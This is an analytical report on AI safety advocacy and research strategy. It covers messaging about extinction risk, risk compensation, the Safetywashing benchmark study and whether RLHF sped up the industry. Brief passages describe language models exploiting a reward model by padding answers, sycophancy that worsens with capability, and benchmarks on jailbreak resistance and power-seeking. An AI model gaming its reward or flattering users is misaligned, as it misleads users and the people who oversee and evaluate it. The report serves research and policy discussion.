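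A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. This is some evidence that Shlegeris is right about strength, though opinion had also moved in the meantime. It isn't evidence about frankness, because a legislator can propose modest rules and still explain that she fears extinction. No one has yet tried arguing for the same bill both with and without mentioning extinction. ControlAI's experience also weakens Soares's point about suspicion. Its statement mentions extinction but asks only for unspecified "binding regulation", and about half of the politicians it met signed anyway.

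### Starting with something else

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, accepts that ControlAI's approach works on members of parliament but argues that it fails with the public. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project collapsed. The founder wants campaigners to start with harms that people can already see, organise those people, and use the pressure to win independent testing and other rules that would also reduce the largest risks.

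The comparison exaggerates the gap, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes a day. Emailing a lawmaker is closer in effort to signing a petition, and ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 such emails. *One year of PauseAI UK* also reports that half of the 300 marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, so concern about extinction did not draw all of them.

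Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a more political case for a broad coalition. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told the website that AI safety would never match the industry's money unless it allied itself with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. John Sherman, who makes videos about extinction risk for a general audience, thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners did something similar by linking traffic pollution, which people can smell, to global warming.

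The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction risk. People who protest against a data centre want to stop it, and their leaders may end the campaign in return for a new law on electricity prices. He also thinks a clumsy mass movement could damage AI safety's two assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Defenders of the coalition can answer that there is little to lose, because extinction already ranked last among people's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI.

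Whether Leicht is right depends on what the coalition asks for. Independent testing before release would help with both fraud and loss of control, so the coalition could win it by campaigning about fraud and still reduce the risk of loss of control. Blocking one data centre would not reduce that risk, because the developer would build in another town.

### Quiet work and public awareness

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has argued that most of the field's progress came from quiet work. Staff at the British institute, for example, had the prime minister's attention in November 2026, while ControlAI's bill did not have his support. Quiet advisers also work where most decisions are made. According to lgonza, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

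Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because people who advise ministers in private do not publish what they said or what changed as a result. Plain speaking also played some part in the creation of the British institute. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* that AI could destroy the human race. The warning did not stop the government from choosing him two months later to lead the taskforce that became the institute.

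Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French AI safety group CeSIA, thinks the field's main obstacle is a lack of awareness. He thinks careful policy proposals achieve little while the people who would have to adopt them don't know what they are for. Alfour agrees, and a British survey gives them some support. It asked adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only 9 per cent mentioned AI, while 58 per cent mentioned climate change and 42 per cent mentioned nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

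Segerie and Muehlhauser could both be right about different stages. A minister has to hear of loss of control before she has any reason to ask an institute about it, and then she needs somebody to tell her what to do. They disagree in practice because a donor has to choose whether to fund raising awareness or giving advice next.

### Tests on the public and on researchers

Campaigners' results cannot show how another message would have done, so controlled tests matter. The tests so far have measured different things, and messages about extinction do much better on some measures than on others.

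In their experiments on distraction, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about extinction risk took it more seriously. The change was small, but five short texts were enough to produce it, and it was in the direction campaigners want.

Getting people to act is harder. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38, while extinction came last with 14. The group had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

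The index ranks the messages but doesn't show how many more people would write to their MP after reading one instead of another. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the public was not apathetic. The founder explains the ranking by saying that people act on harms that are specific, local and immediate, and that they feel able to fight. A data centre meets all of these conditions, while superintelligence meets none of them, at least for someone who has just read a page about it.

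Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for the same pattern. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the usual extinction story and their own lives. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children showed the most promise. The Seismic Foundation and a campaign agency helped write the paper, so it is not fully independent of Seismic's polling. Messages about jobs did less well in Social Change Lab's trial, which suggests that the best alternative to talking about extinction depends on the country, the wording and the options offered.

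Seismic also reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, although campaigners were talking about existential risk more than before. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show whether concern would have fallen further if the campaigners had kept quiet.

*UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation of AI, so no message is likely to increase that support much. If most people already agree, a campaigner gains more by getting them to act on their opinion than by strengthening it. This counts against opening with extinction when addressing the public. The objection is weaker in a meeting with an MP, where the campaigner can ask for the action in person.

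Experiments on lawmakers are rare. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and recorded who engaged. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information. Clicking a link indicates little about how a legislator would vote, though, and the emails did not compare extinction with milder subjects. ControlAI could make that comparison by randomly assigning lawmakers to receive a first email about either extinction or national security, then counting how many agreed to meet and how many later signed.

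In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences to rate introductory readings by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They rated Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* highest and gave low ratings to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Steinhardt's essays also take the risks of future AI seriously, so the researchers may have disliked Carlsmith's philosophical style rather than his conclusion. The study had no control group and measured reactions to the readings, not changes of mind.

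There is much less evidence about trust in the speaker, and most of it is anecdotal. Soares thinks listeners notice when advocates hide their main concern. A commenter on his post warned that treating a contentious claim as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. Another reader had noticed that critics of effective altruism often believe it asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and resent this as a rhetorical trick. Someone who thinks the risk is 25 per cent should say so, because otherwise people may assume she means one in a million.

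Sherman's case shows how quickly an advocate can lose trust. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement in 2025 and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He later said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The man had written about existential risk from AI and had used the online forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Opponents will connect everyone who speaks frankly about extinction, even calmly, with incidents like these.

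### Is it wrong to leave out one's main reason?

Even if leaving out extinction worked better, it might still be dishonest. Alfour told his critics that they judged honesty only by its results. He thinks many people in the field value honesty for its own sake, but that predictions of failure scared them out of being honest. If so, whether it was right to be frank never depended on his campaign's success.

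People often support the same law for different reasons, and that isn't dishonest. PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together and were open about having different worries. A campaigner who fears extinction can also honestly tell parents that chatbots may harm their children, if she believes it and thinks that risk alone would justify the rules she proposes.

Oliver Habryka suspects that ControlAI failed this test when it campaigned against deepfakes. He thought its staff did not really consider deepfakes a huge problem and mainly wanted to slow AI down. In his view, strict rules on deepfakes would not be worth having if extinction were not a danger. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone and said that Habryka had never sent him the argument. Whoever is right, advocates can ask themselves whether they would still want a law if AI could not cause extinction. If not, they are asking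 people to accept it for reasons that they themselves find insufficient.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls allowed something close to what the coalition-builders want. He wrote that citizens may argue from their listeners' beliefs without holding them, as long as they are sincere and say openly that they don't hold them. Soares suggests a similar approach for a meeting with a senator. The advocate says what she thinks the danger is, adds that the senator need not agree, and offers to work together where their interests overlap. She can then spend the rest of the meeting on bioweapons without deceiving anyone.

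How much a speaker has to volunteer also depends on who is listening and why. Someone reading a campaigner's leaflet about data centres knows it was written to win support, but a minister relies on her adviser for a full picture of the risks. If he tells her only about fraud, she may choose to require labels on AI-generated video, which is a reasonable response to fraud but does nothing to keep superintelligence under control. Even without lying, he would have denied her the chance to decide about the danger that worried him most.

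This leaves room for Sherman's indirect approach, as long as it eventually gets to extinction. A campaigner can start with jobs and mention extinction later. If she never intends to mention it, she is relying on her audience not to find out that she is worried about it.

People can be honest about the risk without repeating Soares's message. One commenter disagreed with him on many subjects, including the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but still endorsed his advice about speaking without shame. The commenter would say plainly that there is a real threat and that society should do more about it.

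## How can safety research speed up capabilities, and can the effect be measured?

Safety research could bring dangerous AI systems closer even if everyone in the field spoke frankly about extinction. It might make models perform better, make products reliable enough to sell, teach developers how to design better models, or encourage them to take more risks. Researchers can measure the effect on performance fairly well, but they have little more than theory and guesswork for the other effects.

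### Four routes from safety work to faster progress

Some safety methods improve a model's performance directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of training a model on what its users prefer. Users prefer accurate summaries and code that runs, so a model that learns to please them also becomes more competent. Research on truthfulness can have the same effect. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, the right amount of confidence in them, and the honesty to report them. Honesty and well-judged confidence are safety goals, but every developer already wants accuracy, and a project on truthfulness may mostly improve accuracy.

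Capabilities research can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, makes models more accurate and more robust. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause an accident.

A safety method can speed up AI development by increasing sales, even if it doesn't make the model more capable. Suppose a bank won't let a chatbot talk to customers because it sometimes invents interest rates. A safety team trains the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know, the bank buys it, and the developer spends some of the money on a larger model. How much this speeds up development depends on whether the developer was short of money. If investors would have paid for the larger model anyway, the sale makes little difference.

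Understanding a model can help someone design a better one, which is the usual worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. For example, a researcher who wants to check a model for deception might work out how it keeps track of names in a long document. If she publishes her findings, an engineer could use them to build a model that does the same job with less computing power.

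Finally, a developer that trusts its safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that RLHF may be an example, because it made models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

### How greater safety could increase the danger

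In the best-known claim about risk compensation, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

The essay models a single AI developer that decides how capable a system to deploy. The developer's expected benefit is the chance that everyone survives, multiplied by what survival is worth to it. In the essay's main example, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work that other people have done. Survival is worth C + k to the developer, where k is the value of life without the system, and a catastrophe is worth zero. The developer does best by setting C equal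 to S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is no larger than k.

For illustration, let k be 1. With one unit of safety work, the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. With two units, it deploys a system of capability 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. With four units, it deploys a system of capability 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent. More safety work makes any given system less dangerous, but the developer responds by choosing a much more capable one.

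This result assumes that extra capability never stops being valuable. The essay uses aircraft to show what happens when it does stop. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Making them safe enough to use therefore led to more deaths at first. But pilots have little to gain from flying recklessly, so later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight. The essay leaves open whether risk compensation is large or small in AI.

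Competition could make the problem worse. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from one to three, and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. In every round, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches level three has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

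A disaster does 1 unit of harm to each state, and winning does none. Losing does between 0 and 1 unit, an amount Stafford and colleagues call enmity, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The researchers then looked for equilibria, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own strategy. Where there were several, they chose the one with the lowest risk of disaster.

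Now suppose that scientists make the most powerful version safer. If the states don't change their behaviour, the total risk falls. But one of them may decide that the powerful version has become worth the gamble, which puts pressure on the other to take more risks too. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts at level two and the other at level one, and deploying a version one level below a state's knowledge carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The last column of this table applies the paper's formulas to four cases:

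| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead. If they draw level, they deploy the weaker version. | About 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the other waits. If they draw level, they deploy the most powerful one. | About 10% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version. | About 17% |
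| 6% | Both always deploy their most powerful version. | About 6% |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even a cut to 6 per cent leaves the states worse off than they were at 22 per cent. Stafford and colleagues found that such reversals are less likely between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the powerful version anyway and making it safer therefore helps. The researchers suggested that scientists should sometimes hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the risk substantially, or make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

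The model shows that safety work can backfire, but not how often it does. Nobody knows what numbers to put in for real AI developers. The states in the model know exactly how dangerous each version is, whereas AI companies and their critics disagree enormously about the danger. However, Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when there were more than two racers.

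Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model of companies competing to develop AI, built by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others. Its results are less alarming. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough in this model too, but total risk rises above its original level only under two restrictive assumptions, a case Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It is therefore safer to conclude that competition may cancel some of the benefit of safety research than that the research increases total risk.

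In the model, safety improvements do the most good when companies care little about safety. Such a company already pushes performance as far as it can afford, so it cannot respond to better safeguards by taking much more risk. Critics who think AI companies are reckless therefore have less reason to worry about risk compensation than those who think the companies are fairly careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is some evidence that rivals push one another into taking risks, but the experiment doesn't show how people would react if the unsafe option became safer.

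### When would the harm outweigh the benefit?

Suppose a safety method removes s percentage points of extinction risk but brings dangerous systems forward by t months, and each extra month of preparation would have removed r points. The method reduces the total risk only if s is greater than r × t, so one would need to know all three values to judge it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 0.5 and r is 0.2. The break-even point is then 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5 months. The method would reduce risk by a net 0.3 points if it brought dangerous systems forward by one month, but increase risk by a net 0.3 points if it brought them forward by four months.

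People who disagree about a safety method may really disagree about r. Someone who expects little from another month of preparation might put r at 0.05, and would accept the method even if it shortened the time to prepare by nine months. If they instead thought governments were about to agree on strict controls, they might put r at 1, and would reject the method if it shortened that time by more than two weeks. The value of r probably also changes over time. A month just before dangerous systems arrive may be worth more than a month now, because researchers will be able to study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

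The value of t depends on what would have happened without the work. A method might save developers six months compared with never having it, but t is only one month if a rival would have discovered it a month later.

Defenders of safety research often make this point, but the same reasoning can reduce s. If the rival would have found the whole method, including the part that makes models safer, then the world would have had nearly all the safety benefit anyway. With s at 0.5 when nobody else would have found the safety part, and r still at 0.2, the possibilities look like this:

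| What would have happened without the safety team | s | t | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have found the method | 0.5 | 6 months | Up by 0.7 points |
| A rival would have found the profitable part a month later, but not the safety part | 0.5 | 1 month | Down by 0.3 points |
| A rival would have found all of it a month later | About 0 | 1 month | Up by about 0.2 points |

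The best case for a safety team is therefore one where others were about to develop the profitable part of its method but not the safety part. The third case assumes that dangerous systems are more than a month away, so the rival's version would have arrived before them.

Risk compensation also affects s. A method that would remove 0.5 points of risk if developers behaved as before might remove only 0.1 once they release a riskier product. At r = 0.2, the break-even point would fall from two and a half months to two weeks.

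All three quantities are hard to measure. Researchers can sometimes estimate t from how close rivals were to the same idea, but they can only guess at s and r, because nobody has observed how often advanced AI causes extinction.

### Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule

Researchers can't measure how many months a safety method speeds up AI development or how much extinction risk it removes, but they could test its effects on a model, as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022. A researcher first measures how much her method improves a safety property, such as resistance to attack. She then measures its effect on general capabilities, such as how accurately the model labels photographs or how well it plays video games.

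A method contributes to differential progress if it improves safety relative to capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika took this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They recommended that more cautious researchers go further and choose methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged. Because a more intelligent system can also avoid mistakes, they set no rule against improving capabilities in general. But they were concerned that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, and that plenty of other people are already working to increase it.

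They illustrated the rule with anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher could improve the results just by building a more accurate one. But some methods improve anomaly detection with hardly any gain in accuracy, and the rule is to prefer these.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. They replied that many neglected problems don't require this, and that researchers can wait for others to build the stronger models. They doubted that a well-meaning company could stay ahead of the whole field for long, and thought the extra money might do more good in safety research anyway. They accepted that safety work could create a false sense of security, but thought companies with no credible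 safety effort were the bigger problem in 2022.

Following the rule strictly could lead researchers to discard very good work. With r again at 0.2, one method might remove 0.1 points of risk without affecting capabilities, while another removes a full point but brings dangerous systems forward by a month, for a net reduction of 0.8 points. A researcher who insisted on leaving capabilities unchanged would choose the first method, which does an eighth as much good. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has defended research on human feedback on similar grounds.

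Developers are also more likely to adopt a safety method if it helps them, or at least requires little sacrifice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. This loss is often called the alignment tax, and a technique that lowers it lets the same developer get more safety for the same sacrifice. Redwood Research adds that developers don't always choose safety measures by weighing what they gain against what they give up. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that researchers should lower the tax, so they disagree with their critics only when it becomes negative and the safer model is also the better product.

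A defender of the strict rule could reply that people are bad judges of their own work. A researcher at an AI company has a strong incentive to believe that her useful method is also very safe, and she can choose values of s and t that support this belief. She would find it harder to dispute a measured rise in capabilities. The strict rule may therefore work better as a guide for people under commercial pressure than as a way to judge which research did the most good.

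The rule also covers only one of the four routes. The bank's chatbot would pass the test, because admitting ignorance doesn't raise its scores in mathematics or coding, but it would still bring in money for a larger model. A discovery about how a model works would pass when published but might inspire a better design two years later. No test on the model can show how its developer will behave once the developer feels safer.

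### The Safetywashing study

Hendrycks later helped apply the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. If larger models automatically do better on a "safety" benchmark, a company can present an ordinary gain in capabilities as progress on safety, which is known as safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which benchmarks allow this.

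"Safetywashing" first gives each model a single capabilities score. It takes the results of 26 chat models, from a tiny version of Qwen to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescales them so that each test has the same average and spread. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most. This score accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation, because models that are good at one test are usually good at the others. Mixtral scored 4.85, Llama 3 70B 4.58, and the small Qwen model −7.56.

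They then gave the same models the safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For each benchmark they calculated a Spearman correlation, which here compares the models' ranking by safety with their ranking by capability. It is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if they are exact opposites. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

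| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with deliberately tricky language questions | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
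| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and other altered text | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks generated by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
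| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids biased guesses when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyber-attacks | −86.0% |
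| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the capabilities score with the amount of computing used in training, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the chat models. The correlation between computing and TruthfulQA scores, for example, was 83.1 per cent. A company could therefore raise its "truthfulness" score just by training a larger model.

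Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks were largely measuring capabilities. They also found that the name of a research area is a poor guide to whether its benchmarks do this. Resistance to attack, for example, might come with intelligence, because a truly clever system would not fall for simple tricks, or it might be separate, since becoming immune to a poison does not make a person cleverer. The results differed by type of attack. More capable models did much better on altered text, but not on jailbreaks. Among image models, accuracy had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with success on naturally confusing photographs, but −41.8 per cent with resistance to pictures that an attacker had subtly changed.

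The study cites Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a test for bias, as an example of a developer using a misleading benchmark. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the accompanying text, and others cannot. The answerable questions mainly test reading, and scores on them had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capabilities. BBQ's creators included these questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

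Ren and colleagues think incentives explain some safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, and researchers may describe capabilities work as safety research to please grantmakers. People also tend to assume that anything a well-known safety researcher publishes is about safety. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure how common each one is.

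### What a high correlation does not prove

The correlations compare different models, but a safety researcher usually wants to know how a new method changes the same model. The study's example of the Brier score shows why this matters. The score rates a model's stated probabilities by adding the error in its confidence to a penalty for remaining uncertain, and lower is better. Suppose one model is right half the time and its stated confidence is always 50 per cent, while another is right nine times out of ten and its stated confidence is always 90 per cent. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the penalty is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy across language models was therefore 95.5 per cent.

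Comparing different companies' models by Brier score mostly compares their accuracy. But the score could fairly show which of two ways of correcting overconfidence works better on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that researchers will keep to such careful uses once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer a measure that leaves out the penalty for uncertainty. That measure's correlation with accuracy was only 20.1 per cent.

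A benchmark that tracks capabilities can also be useful in a safety experiment. Researchers on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors) use GPQA because its science questions are too hard for most people. They can test whether non-experts answer more questions correctly when they can question a model than when they work alone. That difference matters for safety, and the model's own GPQA score doesn't measure it. Ren and colleagues object that many scalable oversight methods just help answer more questions correctly. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but a benchmark's correlation with capabilities isn't enough to establish it.

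A high correlation also doesn't mean that safety work speeds up AI. More capable models may do well on ETHICS simply because they understand the questions better, which doesn't show whether research on moral knowledge improves capabilities. The study is good evidence that companies could exaggerate their progress on safety, but it doesn't estimate how many months sooner any method brought dangerous systems.

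The correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capabilities shows that some safety problems may need less attention. If larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, researchers could leave that problem to the companies and work on sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable. The correlation therefore helps researchers judge what their work would add, even when the benchmark measures something important.

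A strong negative correlation between safety scores and capabilities needs as much care to interpret as a positive one. The WMDP benchmark tests models on dangerous subjects and counts wrong answers as safe. More capable models know more about everything, including these subjects, so they score as less safe. A company can't raise its score by training a more capable model, which makes the benchmark hard to use for safetywashing (presenting capability gains as safety progress), but capabilities still determine most of the result.

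The weaker correlations are uncertain because, with only 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 30 per cent in either direction. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not independent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test that gave models random marks would also have a low correlation.

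Hendrycks and his colleagues had created several of the benchmarks in the study. Of these, MACHIAVELLI did well by their standard, but ETHICS and the set of confusing photographs did badly.

The figures also describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, which are far weaker than those of 2026. A benchmark's correlation with general ability can change as developers adopt new training methods. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI and the confusing photographs once measured something distinct from general ability but no longer do. They therefore want researchers to report this correlation for every new safety benchmark and recheck it as training methods change.

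## Did training on human feedback, a safety method, speed up the industry?

Critics of safety research cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more than any other example. It clearly made language models better products, but nobody knows how much it sped up the industry. Informed guesses range from a few days to nearly four months, partly because people were guessing about different things.

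### How the method works

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model can then continue almost any text, but it may not do what a user wants. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3, its main language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Finally, the language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers,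 and OpenAI adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair has a loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, and r_l is the score of the other. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the contractor would choose as they did. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the gap of 2 gives a probability of 88 per cent and a loss of 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the reward model mistakenly gives the preferred answer 1 and the other 3, the probability is 12 per cent and the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

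The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes. For example, if contractors slightly preferred long answers, the model might start to pad everything it writes. OpenAI therefore kept the model close to its starting point, the version that imitated the contractors, by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty was a constant β times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new version was to give that answer than the old one. Suppose β is 0.2, an invented figure, and a padded answer scores 3 but is 1,000 times more likely to come from the new version. The penalty is about 1.4, which reduces the score to 1.6. A plain answer that scores 2 and is equally likely from both versions has no penalty, so training favours it.

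### Why safety researchers wanted it

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues looked for an alternative to writing an AI system's goal by hand. Nobody can define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot given a rough definition may score well while making a mess. The researchers linked this problem to the wider worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from what people want.

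Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The contractors picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement nobody knew how to specify in a formula. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that removing the need for hand-written goals would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do, so usefulness was part of their case for the method from the beginning.

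Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives a further reason for developing the basic method, which was to convince other researchers that training on human judgements was practical. He expected simple human feedback to fail once AI systems did things that people could not judge, and he wanted researchers to work on remedies, such as using AI systems to help the human judges. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to had no interest in the remedies, because they thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

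In the discussion under his essay, Christiano admitted that he had expected the remedies to start working on a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but they had needed models about 100 times larger. He considered this the best argument that his work had done little good. Safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models.

### What InstructGPT achieved

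OpenAI called the models it trained in this way InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time.

The small model was better than the large one at the requests OpenAI's customers sent, most of which asked it to write something or come up with ideas, though it did not know more. RLHF made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, an example of the alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of this loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

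The effects on safety were mixed. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made up facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When told to write toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

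Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF also took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that spending on alignment was, for the time being, a better investment for OpenAI's customers than training larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, because companies adopt methods that are profitable. But it also means a safety team had found a cheaper way to improve the product than the one the rest of the company was pursuing.

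### Christiano's defence and the case of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with much the same method, on 30 November 2022. Two months later Christiano argued that RLHF had sped up AI very little. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, so RLHF was not yet important to companies' income. He added that others would have developed it anyway by the time it became important. He also argued that safety researchers probably account for a small share of progress, since they are a small share of the people in AI and aren't trying to speed it up. He compared avoiding useful research in order to slow AI down to keeping taxes painful so that voters will oppose new ones.

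OpenAI's own figures count somewhat against the claim about imitation. In 73 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate examples. That is a clear advantage, but the percentage doesn't measure how much better the answers were. OpenAI later sold one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them, though OpenAI may also have changed other things.

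Oliver Habryka disagreed strongly in the discussion under the essay. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which according to a Reuters report had gained users faster than any product before it. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's popularity to the chat window, the easy access and the improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. He argued that people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out at the latest when GPT-4 was released, which happened three and a half months after ChatGPT came out.

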